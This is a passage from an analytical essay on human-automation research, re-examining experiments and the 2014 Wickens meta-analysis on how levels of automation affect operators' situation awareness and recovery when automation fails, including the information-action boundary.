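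Level 8 does not fit the chain easily, because it combined better understanding with worse recovery. A plausible explanation is that the questions were about the boxes, such as which had priority and which were finished. Someone could answer those well and still not realise that the computer had stopped working. "Situation awareness" therefore covers at least two things, knowing the state of the task and knowing the state of the automation. An experiment that measures only the first may miss the loss of awareness that affects recovery.

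Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) got results much closer to the prediction with a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person controls from a distance. As automation increased, routine performance improved and operators reported less workload, but their awareness declined and they did worse when they had to take over.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, added a second task, so participants had to monitor a separate display while controlling a dynamic process. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment, with 30 participants, five levels of automation and gauge monitoring as the second task. Automated and manual control alternated on a schedule, with automation on for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and these conditions were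 compared with fully manual and fully automated control.

Longer periods of automation changed people's perceived workload and let them monitor the gauge better, but had little effect on awareness. The level of automation affected awareness and performance on the main task, but had little influence on workload or gauge monitoring. If freeing attention lowers awareness, as the chain assumes, then the longer automation that freed attention should have lowered awareness too. It may not have done so because people kept returning to manual control, which could have refreshed their picture of the task each time.

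### Why a second task matters

If the chain is right, a second task should decide which way awareness goes. With nothing else to do, people can invest their freed attention in the automated task and may end up knowing more about it. With something else to do, they will tend to know less. The experiments line up with this only in part:

| Experiment | Second task | Awareness with more automation |
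|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris (1995) | No | Fell |
| Endsley and Kaber (1999) | No | Rose when the computer chose targets or shared the choice |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) | No | Fell |
| Lorenz and colleagues (2002) | Yes | Operators investigated faults more when the software carried out the recovery |
| Kaber and Endsley (2004) | Yes | Highest at intermediate levels |

At face value, these results are nearly the opposite of the prediction. Awareness fell in two of the three experiments without a second task, and it did not fall steadily in either of the two with one. But the experiments also differed in task, display and measure, and five results are too few to separate the effects of those differences.

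The 1999 and 2004 experiments give the fairest comparison because the same researchers ran both, using levels of automation from the same taxonomy. People understood the situation well even under full automation when they had no second task, but when they had one, their awareness was highest at intermediate levels. We would expect this if a second task uses up the attention that the most automated systems free. The experiments also differed in their scheduled returns to manual control, so the comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it.

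How much a second task competes for attention probably matters more than whether there is one. A gauge that needs a glance every minute leaves plenty of attention for the main task, while a conversation with a dispatcher may leave almost none. Participants who earn most of their points from the second task also have a good reason to neglect the first. Neglecting a machine that rarely fails can be a sensible use of time, so whether it counts as complacency depends on how reliable the machine is.

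An experiment that leaves out the second task removes one of the main ways in which automation could do harm. In a workplace, that harm can depend on what employers do with the time that automation frees. An employer who automates a control room task and then gives the operator three more plants to watch has added a second task.

### Why intermediate levels once looked best

If people lose track when the machine does everything and have too much to do when it does nothing, an intermediate level of automation might preserve their awareness and still capture most of the routine benefit. Endsley and Kiris's results encouraged this hypothesis, because people who kept some control over decisions lost less awareness.

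The experiment with the coloured boxes seemed to confirm the hypothesis, and Kaber and Endsley reported improved performance at intermediate levels. But students addressed the most boxes at levels 2 and 3 ("low-intermediate" in the report) and let the fewest reach the centre at levels 7 and 8 ("upper-intermediate"). The hypothesis is hard to refute if success at any level from 2 to 8 on a ten-level scale supports it.

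The two levels with the worst recovery, Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, were also among the best in normal running, each on a different measure. The trade-off therefore appeared among the intermediate levels, which were supposed to avoid it. Several of these levels also have the student and the computer generate options jointly, which hurt performance, perhaps because students had to check the computer's options as well as produce their own.

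Later results cast more doubt on the idea of a single best level of automation. In the 2004 experiment, performance was best with low-level automation. Awareness was highest at intermediate levels, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. With the telerobot, more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance during failures, so the best level depended on how much weight one gives to each. Lorenz and colleagues found that operators could make good use of a high level of automation.

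The advice is still given despite this evidence. Johnson (2025) cites the 2004 experiment as showing that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance and supported awareness, compared with fully manual and fully automatic control. The claim about awareness matches the original abstract, but according to that abstract, low-level automation produced the best performance.

The advice to choose a medium level of automation would be more defensible if it specified which work people should keep. Endsley and Kiris's explanation suggests that people should keep some of the decisions. In the box experiment, recovery was better when students took part in carrying out each action, which suggests that people should keep some of that work. These aims can conflict, and the advice to choose a medium level gives no basis for preferring one. Experiments that compare automated information with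 automated recommendations address the question of decisions more directly.

### Whether lost awareness causes poor recovery

The last link, between lost awareness and poor recovery, matters most in practice. If lost awareness causes poor recovery, a display that restores awareness should also improve recovery, but it may not if the two merely occur together.

Endsley and Kiris showed that poor awareness and slow recovery occur together. But when an experimenter varies the level of automation and observes both, the level could be affecting each separately. For example, a passive operator may know less about the situation and also be slower to act, even when told exactly what has gone wrong. Differences between people could produce the same correlation, since someone who is tired will tend to answer questions badly and recover slowly, whatever the automation is doing. The box experiment cannot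 settle this either, because it measured awareness and recovery in different trials.

Some researchers use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, applied it to experienced operators docking a spacecraft. The strength of each route is the product of its two coefficients:

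- **Through workload:** (−0.576) × (−0.590) ≈ 0.34. Automation reduced workload, and lower workload went with better docking.
- **Through awareness:** 0.503 × 0.348 ≈ 0.18. Automation raised awareness, and higher awareness went with better docking.

Here automation improved awareness, contrary to the trade-off's third prediction. The analysis compares docking performance with and without the aid, so it doesn't show how operators cope when the aid fails. Only the first half of each route can be causal evidence. Changing the automation shows its effect on awareness, provided the two conditions are otherwise alike. The link from awareness to docking is a correlation, because nobody assigned operators to be more or less aware. More skilled operators may have both known more and docked better.

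Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, deal with part of this problem by following the same people over time. Participants in a simulated air traffic control task had automated help with aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been using the less automated version resolved it faster. Throughout the session, participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task. Comparing a person's good moments with their bad ones removes stable differences between people, such as skill, but not passing influences that affect both the rating and the response. None of the four ratings measures awareness directly.

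A cleaner test would change awareness without changing the automation. Two groups would supervise the same autopilot, and just before it fails, one group would get a short briefing on where the aircraft is and what it is doing. If the briefed group recovers as well as people who had been flying by hand, lost awareness explains the deficit. If they recover worse, something else must cause some of the harm. Studies of displays that show what the automation is doing come closest to this design, although a better display may also change workload and trust.

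Loss of skill is one likely source of the remaining harm, since a pilot can understand a failure and still fly badly. Gawron describes a study of 110 professional pilots in which instructors rated their performance in simulated flight. Those who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and checked their instruments less effectively. In another study, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control had held up, but their cognitive skills had declined, and they recognised failures less well when the automation was absent. The studies therefore disagree about whether manual control and instrument scanning fade. Skills take months or years to fade, and Endsley and Kaber's students spent only forty minutes on the task. An experiment of that length can detect a loss of awareness but would miss most of the harm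 that Bainbridge worried about.

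## What the 2014 meta-analysis measured and found

Experiments on degrees of automation disagree, and most are too small to establish much on their own. The 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and three co-authors combined 18 of them to test all four predictions of the trade-off, and judged that the results confirmed the predictions fairly conclusively. The published scores support this judgment well for routine performance, but much less well for performance when automation fails.

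### Which experiments they included

The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for technical reports not available from publishers. They included experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

In their 2020 reply to critics, Wickens and colleagues describe a stricter rule that also required each experiment to measure either failure performance or situation awareness. Four of the 18 experiments have no score for either. Only nine provide evidence about failures, so citing all 18 would overstate that evidence.

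The researchers sorted the experiments' many measures into six outcomes. Two measure performance on the main task, one in routine operation and one after a breakdown. Two measure performance on a second task in the same situations, as an indirect measure of workload. The last two are people's own workload ratings and their situation awareness.

The meta-analysis measured performance after a failure only when the automation broke down completely and people had to return to manual control, which leaves out some well-known results. The robotic arm experiment by Li and colleagues has scores for routine performance, workload and awareness but none for failure, presumably because its autopilot followed the wrong coordinates and did not stop. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots, which the meta-analysis cites as an example of the trade-off, has only a score for routine performance.

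Awareness is the broadest of the six. It includes answers to questions about the situation and errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation had not flagged. The researchers took these errors as signs of lost awareness, but the errors are also failures of performance, so the awareness result is not fully independent evidence that lost awareness causes poor recovery.

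### How each experiment became a score

The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, with manual control always at 0. One researcher assigned these ranks and two others checked them. They then ranked the same conditions on each outcome, but only where the original article had found a statistically significant difference. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. For example, if one condition beat two others that did not differ significantly from each other, the ranks were 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

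The 2014 meta-analysis compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is calculated from pairs of conditions (Wikipedia, *Kendall rank correlation coefficient*). A pair is concordant if the more automated condition also ranks higher on the outcome, and discordant if it ranks lower. With no ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

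The robotic arm experiment makes a simple example. It had three conditions (manual steering, guidance line and autopilot), which form three pairs. In routine operation each increase in automation improved performance, so all three pairs are concordant:

τ = (3 − 0) / 3 = 1

Ties need an adjustment. The published scores match a variant called tau-b. When only the outcome has ties, its formula is

τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

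where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the total number of pairs and T is the number of tied pairs. Endsley and Kiris's experiment with the navigation task scored −0.837 for return-to-manual performance. They compared five arrangements, from deciding alone to full automation, which form ten pairs. Suppose people recovered best after working alone and worst after full automation, with no significant differences among the three arrangements in between. Then three pairs tie and the other seven are discordant:

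τ = (0 − 7) / √(10 × 7) = −7 / 8.37 ≈ −0.837

A handful of conditions can easily produce scores this large. In Wikipedia's example, 30 data points form 435 pairs, of which 395 are concordant and 40 discordant, and tau is 0.816. An experiment with three conditions also yields 0.816 if the most automated one scores higher than the other two and those two tie, which gives two concordant pairs and one tie. Laurencelle (2022), in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes*, warns that tau has different properties from Pearson's r, the usual correlation coefficient, and needs its own interpretation. A mean tau of −0.34 should therefore not be read as an ordinary correlation of that size.

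Finally, the researchers averaged the taus for each outcome, giving every experiment equal weight. They used a t test to check whether each mean differed from zero in the predicted direction.

### The pooled results

The table shows the results for all six outcomes. The last column was recalculated from the published scores and does not appear in the meta-analysis.

| Outcome | Experiments | Rose / no change / fell with more automation | Mean tau | Published one-tailed p | Recalculated two-tailed p |
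|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 / 3 / 1 | 0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 2 / 2 / 5 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Second task, routine | 8 | 3 / 5 / 0 | 0.29 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Workload ratings | 12 | 2 / 4 / 6 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 / 4 / 5 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

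The result for routine performance is strong. People and machine together did better with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments. The average effect has a t value of 4.03, which stays above 3.6 whichever experiment is left out.

The other results are weaker, and only the routine performance result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level on a two-tailed test. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which ignore the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction. They had some justification, since the predictions were decades old, but they would surely have wanted to know if more automation helped people recover from failures.

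The mean second-task result for routine operation is positive (0.29 in the article's table, misprinted as 0.03 in its text), although five of the eight experiments found no difference. None of the three experiments that measured a second task after a breakdown found a difference.

The workload ratings contain a larger error. The t value is −1.284, which falls short of the critical value printed beneath the mean, −1.363, the cut-off for a one-tailed test at 10 per cent. The one-tailed p must therefore be above 0.10. It is about 0.11, twice the published figure of 0.056.

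One of the workload scores also looks doubtful. The researchers scored Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment with the coloured boxes at 0.80, meaning that workload rose with automation. But Kaber and Endsley describe lower workload when the computer chose the targets in an early report of that experiment. If the score should be −0.80, the mean becomes −0.38 and the one-tailed p about 0.02. The evidence that automation reduces workload could therefore be stronger than the meta-analysis suggests, but the result is not secure either way because it depends so much on one score.

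The result for situation awareness is almost exactly at the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Its t value of −1.809 corresponds to a one-tailed p of 0.0503, not 0.049. The difference is too small to matter, but the researchers urged caution about this result because there were so few experiments.

The researchers also looked for a link between awareness and recovery. They wrote that the two experiments with the largest trade-offs, one by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) and one by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), were among those in which awareness fell most. But the largest trade-off in their table is in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), which scored the maximum of 1 for routine performance, the minimum of −1 after a breakdown, and 0 for awareness. Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits their account better, with scores of −0.84 for both awareness and recovery. The scores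 are compatible with lost awareness causing some of the harm, but they don't show that it does.

### How thin the failure result is

The fourth prediction, that people cope worse with failures of more automated systems, depends on nine scores. The scores for the experiments by Reichenbach, by Endsley and Kiris, and by Manzey are close to −1. The score for the telerobot experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley is moderately negative. The scores for two experiments by Lorenz and colleagues cancel each other out. Endsley and Kaber's box experiment has a score close to zero, and two experiments score exactly 0, including one with air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005).

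These nine scores reproduce the published mean of −0.337 and t value of −2.176, so removing them one at a time can show how much the result depends on any one experiment. With eight experiments left, t must be −1.895 or lower to be significant at 5 per cent on a one-tailed test.

| Experiment left out | Its tau | t without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | −1 | −1.71 |
| Endsley and Kiris (1995) | −0.837 | −1.71 |
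| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | −0.816 | −1.71 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) | −0.408 | −1.87 |
| Lorenz and colleagues (2002), negative result | −0.333 | −1.92 |
| Either experiment scoring 0 | 0 | −2.24 |
| Endsley and Kaber (1999) | 0.025 | −2.28 |
| Lorenz and colleagues (2002), positive result | 0.333 | −2.85 |

Leaving out any one of the four most negative experiments makes the result non-significant, even on the more lenient one-tailed test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.69 to 0.02, which includes both a severe effect and no effect.

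A t test is also a questionable choice for nine scores that can take only a few values. An alternative test assumes that automation makes no difference, so each score is as likely to be positive as negative. The seven non-zero scores can have 128 combinations of signs, and six of those give a mean at least as negative as the observed one. The one-tailed p is therefore 0.047, which is still significant at the 0.05 level, but only barely.

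Both tests treat the nine experiments as independent, but several share researchers. Endsley or Kaber worked on three, and Lorenz and colleagues ran two. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran two of the three with the most negative scores, and Manzey and Onnasch also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Experiments by the same people tend to share tasks, measures and ideas about what counts as a failure. Averaging within each research group leaves four or five scores. This reduces the t value to between −1.4 and −1.7, depending on how the groups are drawn, while statistical significance would require −2.1 or lower. The correction is crude because related experiments still add some information, but treating all nine as independent overstates the evidence.

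The researchers also argued for the trade-off on the grounds that routine performance scored higher than return-to-manual performance in nearly every experiment that measured both. They counted eight of nine experiments, but Endsley and Kiris's has no routine score, so the correct count is seven of eight. This pattern supports only the claim that performance drops more when more automation fails. One of the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues fits the pattern, with scores of 0.82 for routine performance and 0.33 after a breakdown, although people in that experiment recovered better with more automation.

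None of this is evidence against the fourth prediction. Five of the nine scores are negative, three of them strongly, and only one is clearly positive. The average effect is probably harmful, but the meta-analysis can't show how harmful, or rule out an average effect of zero.

The failure score was much more negative across the six experiments that crossed the information-action boundary than across the full set.

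### What significance coding discards

The researchers used tau instead of the standard meta-analytic method, which measures the size of the effect in each experiment and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They explained that few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the standard method would have forced them to drop many of the 18. They could have estimated the sizes from F ratios, which many of the articles did report, but an F ratio for several conditions shows only that they differ, not whether performance follows the order of automation. Tau uses that order without assuming equal steps between systems, which suits an ordinal ranking. The researchers acknowledged that their method was unconventional and cited other reviews that had departed from the standard approach for similar reasons.

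These are good reasons for choosing the method, but it still loses a lot of information. A significant difference of one second counts as much as a significant difference of one minute. Whether a difference is significant depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. Suppose automation worsens recovery by half a standard deviation. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups would detect this about one time in four, so it would usually score 0. With 100 people in each group, it would detect the same effect about 94 per cent of the time and usually score −1.

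The researchers thought this coarseness might have led them to underestimate the trends. That is possible, because small experiments often miss real effects and score 0. But the method can also exaggerate them, since an experiment with two conditions scores the full −1 for any significant harm, however slight. The scores don't show which of these problems matters more.

A tau of 0 can also be misleading. If no conditions differ significantly, T equals N in the formula for tau, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Tau is then undefined. Treating it as 0 reports a failure to detect a difference as the absence of a relationship, but an experiment with a few dozen participants can miss a relationship that exists.

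Manual control causes a less obvious difficulty. Take an experiment with manual control and two automated systems, and consider two possible results:

- People recover equally badly from failures of both automated systems, and do better if they worked by hand all along.
- People recover from a failure of the simpler system as well as if they had worked by hand, and do worse only with the more automated one.

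Both results have two discordant pairs and one tie, so both have a tau of −0.816. The first would support only the weak reading of the trade-off, while the second would suggest that a designer could add some automation without doing harm. Yet the researchers concluded that each increase in automation seems to bring more risk. A negative mean tau can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show which increases did the harm.

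Jamieson and Skraaning used the same ranking method to score their own experiment, but wrote that they had "lingering questions about the validity" of using it to draw conclusions about degrees of automation. They did not say what the questions were.

### Expertise, second tasks and other possible explanations

The researchers checked whether differences between the experiments could explain why the results varied. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks, and the way the display presented the automated process made no difference, though the researchers were reluctant to conclude from so few experiments that good displays don't help. Practice time varied, but mostly because some tasks were harder to learn than others. No experiment had trained people by letting them experience a failure first, so the researchers could not test whether such training helps.

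The finding about expertise provides almost no evidence about failures, because that comparison is between one experiment with experts and eight with students. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning list the other four, of which only Metzger and Parasuraman's has a return-to-manual score, which is 0. Another of the four, by Calhoun and colleagues (2009), used military personnel who were new to the task.

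Removing these four experiments makes the predictions look better, as Jamieson and Skraaning suggested it would. The mean for routine performance rises from 0.51 to 0.66, return-to-manual performance goes from −0.34 to −0.38, and awareness from −0.29 to −0.40. The four excluded experiments average only 0.05 on routine performance, but their scores (−0.82, 0, 0 and 1) are too scattered for that average to be a good guide to how students differ from other participants, or to what the next experiment with professionals would find. Wickens and colleagues have since accepted that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback, and explained that few such data existed in 2013.

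The finding about the number of tasks is more surprising, since a second task should make awareness fall more. Of the four experiments with a single task, three measured awareness, and those three have a mean score of −0.29, compared with −0.30 for the eight experiments with several tasks. For return-to-manual performance, the difference is the opposite of what would be expected, with −0.41 for three single-task experiments and −0.30 for six others.

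This is some evidence against the idea that people lose awareness because a second task takes up the attention that automation frees. But the three single-task awareness scores are −0.84, −0.63 and 0.60, so their average could easily have been very different. The experiments also differed in many other ways. A convincing test would give two groups the same automation and add a second task for only one of them.

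### Later pooled analyses

No later meta-analysis seems to have ranked systems by degree of automation and pooled data on how people perform when those systems fail. Griffiths and colleagues (2025) still cite the 2014 meta-analysis for the general pattern, but note that there are exceptions.

Other researchers have pooled evidence on related questions. Vasta and Biondi looked at workload and attention in partly automated driving, not at recovery. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed how well drivers in simulators take back control after automated driving. That is close to return-to-manual performance, but the review does not address whether drivers would recover better if the system were less automated.

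*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) is a larger project that combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies. Its main result for performance is that people with better awareness tend to do moderately better at their tasks. This fits the idea that awareness helps people recover from failures, but it is a correlation across many kinds of task and does not show what happens to awareness as automation increases.

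The closest recent claim about failures comes from *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as circumstances change. Johnson reports a modest improvement in safety and failure management of about 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) and suggests that adaptive systems can reduce the trade-off. However, the comparison group includes both fixed automation and manual control. The outcome also combines recovery from failures with measures of awareness and detection of critical events, so the combined outcome could improve even if recovery did not.

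A new version of the 2014 analysis could include more data. For example, Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students, half with automation that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and half with automation that resolved the conflicts itself. Students with the less automated version recovered faster, which would score −1 for return-to-manual performance if only speed counted. Adding that score to the nine earlier ones would move the mean to −0.40 and the one-tailed p to about 0.01. But a fair update would require searching for every comparison since 2013, including those that found no difference, rather than adding one convenient experiment. It would preferably also use effect sizes instead of ranks.

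## Showing information versus recommending an action

The 2014 meta-analysis also suggested that failures become much more harmful once a system recommends what to do, rather than only showing a person what is going on. This point in the ranking is called the information-action boundary, and it falls between the second stage of automation, information analysis, and the third, action selection.

Suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure is falling. A monitor could display "probable internal bleeding" and leave the nurse to choose the treatment, or it could display a specific treatment, such as "give two units of blood." If the hypothesis is right, the hospital can greatly improve the monitor's diagnosis at little risk, but should think hard before adding a recommendation.

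### Why choosing might matter

The meta-analysis explains the boundary with the generation effect, a finding from memory research. In experiments by Slamecka and Graf (1978), people remembered words better when they produced them from a clue than when they only read them. By analogy, a nurse who chooses the treatment should remember more about the patient. Endsley and Kiris suggested something similar for their navigation task.

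The analogy is loose because the generation effect is about remembering what one produced, while an operator taking over from failed automation mostly needs to know other things, such as what the process is doing now.

A rival explanation is that people can follow a recommendation without looking at the evidence. A nurse told to give blood can do so without thinking about the patient, while a nurse told only that the patient is probably bleeding must still think about the patient to decide what to do. On this account, the nurse who follows the recommendation never took the information in, rather than taking it in and forgetting it.

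The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the benefit comes from generating the choice, people should make their own choice before they see the machine's, and making them read the evidence won't be enough. If the problem is that people skip the evidence, getting them to check it should be enough. The explanations also differ in which failures cause harm. Skipping the evidence causes harm when the advice is wrong, whereas weaker memory should also cause harm when the automation stops working.

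### When the advice is wrong

In an early study from 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared two aids for an air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later wrote that one aid reported the target's status and the other gave a recommendation, and that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a more realistic test with 27 commercial pilots. Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, and the two stalls require roughly opposite recovery actions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do.

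*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment in more detail. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking caused by ice, so pilots could feel signs of ice without relying on the aid. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time.

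Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but inaccurate information left them worse off than having no aid. Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

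This is good evidence that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information. It is also evidence that wrong information alone can do a lot of harm, which is easy to forget when considering the boundary hypothesis. It is a little unclear what the command group saw. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, describe a display of the appropriate response, but other researchers later described one that also showed the icing condition. If the command display left out the location of the ice, its users had less to check the advice against, and the missing information could account for some of the extra harm.

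In their work on icing, Bragg and colleagues thought a command display, which recommends an action, might be better in an emergency such as a stall, where the pilot must act at once and a slow decision may be as bad as a wrong one. They preferred the status display when there is more time, or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated military command task to compare one aid that supplied information with three that supported the decision to different extents. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that every aid in that study improved performance when it was accurate, but that people's decisions became less accurate when the aids were wrong, most of all with an aid that named a single best option. The harm therefore depended on how far the aid narrowed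 the choice, as well as on whether it recommended an action.

### When the automation stops working

Manzey and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on the boundary between showing information and recommending an action because they automated one stage at a time. They trained 56 engineering students on a later version of the spacecraft simulator that Lorenz and colleagues had used. When something in the cabin's air supply broke, the student had to find the fault, order the right repair, and manually keep the oxygen or pressure within limits during the one-minute repair.

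One group of 14 students did all this unaided. Three other groups of 14 each had an aid that diagnosed the fault. In one group the aid only gave the diagnosis, in another it also listed the actions to take, and in the third it carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The aided groups worked manually for a 40-minute block, used their aid for three blocks, and worked manually again for the last block. Near the end of the aided blocks, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis.

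| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, recommendations and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault, with the aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range, with the aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen, last block against first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

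Adding recommendations had almost no effect. Routine performance improved, and performance on return to manual work got worse, when the aid began to carry out the actions. This is one stage later than the boundary hypothesis predicts.

Neither explanation of the boundary fits these results well. Students who read recommended actions for two hours no longer chose their own actions, yet afterwards they controlled the system by hand about as well as students who had kept choosing. The aided groups also did not have to make diagnoses during those two hours, and their diagnoses were no worse once the aid was removed. One reason may be that they kept checking the aid. On average, they looked at more than 90 per cent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, so they were still practising most of the skill.

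A simpler explanation is that people need to use a skill to develop it. The third group was the only one that had not been stabilising the oxygen by hand, and that was the only task it did worse. If this is right, a designer mainly needs to know which skill the operator will have to use after a breakdown, and whether the automation still gives them practice at it.

The evidence for even this drawback is modest. The drawback appeared on one of three measures, and Manzey and colleagues found it by pooling the two groups that still worked by hand and comparing them with the third (p of about 0.04). The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between diagnosis and recommendation, so it gives reason to doubt the boundary but can't rule it out.

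Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid identified that fault correctly. Recommending actions made no clear difference. The diagnosis-only and recommendation groups differed by 7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −30 to 44, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to catch it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the 11 looked at the evidence without taking it in. If so, an interface that forced people to open the evidence before accepting a recommendation would not have helped most of the 18.

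The status display in the icing study did some good, but a bare diagnosis in this simulator didn't protect people, probably because the repair here follows directly from the diagnosis. A student who is told that a particular valve is leaking only has to find the matching repair in a menu. When a piece of information has one obvious response, displaying it is close to recommending that response, so the boundary between the two depends more on the task than on the display.

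Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) used the same simulator to study sleep loss. Each of their 32 engineering students worked one session by day and another at night after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the one that also carried out the repair procedure. Students with the more automated aid had more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, while those with the diagnosis-only aid did not. The evidence was statistically borderline, with p = 0.05 for the time taken to identify faults and p below 0.09 for control of the oxygen.

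Sleepy students were also more careful with the aid. Of the 16 who got a wrong diagnosis from it during the day, 7 followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who got one at night. As in the other experiment, the type of aid made no difference.

In the robotic arm experiment, published in full as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (2014), 36 participants had help with choosing cameras as well as with steering, and the researchers made either the steering automation or the hazard avoidance fail. Performance again suffered severely when automation failed at the later stages, and the researchers concluded that a medium stage seems preferable. In the steering task, that medium stage was the guidance line. When it failed, participants did only slightly worse than with manual steering.

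Whether this supports the information-action boundary depends on whether the guidance line counts as information or as a recommendation. If it is information about the path, the performance loss appeared at the stage the hypothesis predicts or later. But a line that marks the correct route is fairly plainly a recommendation to follow it. In that case, the large loss came between recommending an action and carrying it out, as it did in the Berlin simulator.

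### The score of −0.90

The meta-analysis's main support for the boundary came from six experiments that each included both aids that only informed and aids that recommended or acted. Five are described above, and the sixth, by Cummings and Mitchell (2007), involved operators supervising several unmanned aircraft. Across these six, the published average correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was 0.68, compared with 0.51 across all the experiments. The average correlation between degree of automation and return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments.

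The individual scores show how little is behind the second figure:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | 0.71 | Not measured |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | 1 | Not measured |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 0 | Not measured |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | 0.84 | Not measured |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | 1 | −1 |
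| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | 0.91 | −0.82 |
| Recalculated mean | 0.74 | −0.91 |

Only two of the six experiments have a return-to-manual score. Their mean is (−1 − 0.816) / 2 = −0.908, which matches the published −0.90 apart from rounding. The routine scores average 0.74, slightly more than the published 0.68. The other seven experiments with a return-to-manual score average −0.17. The difference is large, but two experiments are too few to support much of a conclusion.

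Both come from the same group in Berlin and used the same simulator with engineering students. The researchers also found the pattern after looking at several other possible explanations, including expertise, training and the number of tasks. Such a search sometimes produces a striking difference by chance.

A more basic problem is that neither experiment shows harm from recommending an action rather than only giving a diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues compared diagnosis with full execution and had no group that received recommendations and then acted on them by hand, so the harm could have come from the recommendation, the execution or both. Manzey and colleagues did have such a group, and it recovered as well as the diagnosis-only group. That tie, together with worse recovery in the third and most automated aided group, gives the published score of τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.816.

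The meta-analysis nevertheless lists as a key point that harm is most likely when automation moves from the second stage to the third. Its data on breakdowns are at least as consistent with harm being most likely at the move to the fourth stage. Endsley and Kiris's experiment also fits the claim poorly. Every automated version of their navigation aid either advised on the decision or made it, so all of them were already at the third stage or beyond. Performance after a return to manual control still fell strongly as automation increased.

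Experiments on wrong advice provide better evidence for the boundary. They did not contribute to the −0.90 because the meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns as failures. These experiments suggest that a wrong recommendation usually misleads people more than wrong information does, but they don't show that people who have been receiving recommendations are worse at working alone.

### Using both kinds of aid at once

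A system can resolve a problem itself and also show the operator where the problem is, in the hope that the operator will notice if the action fails.

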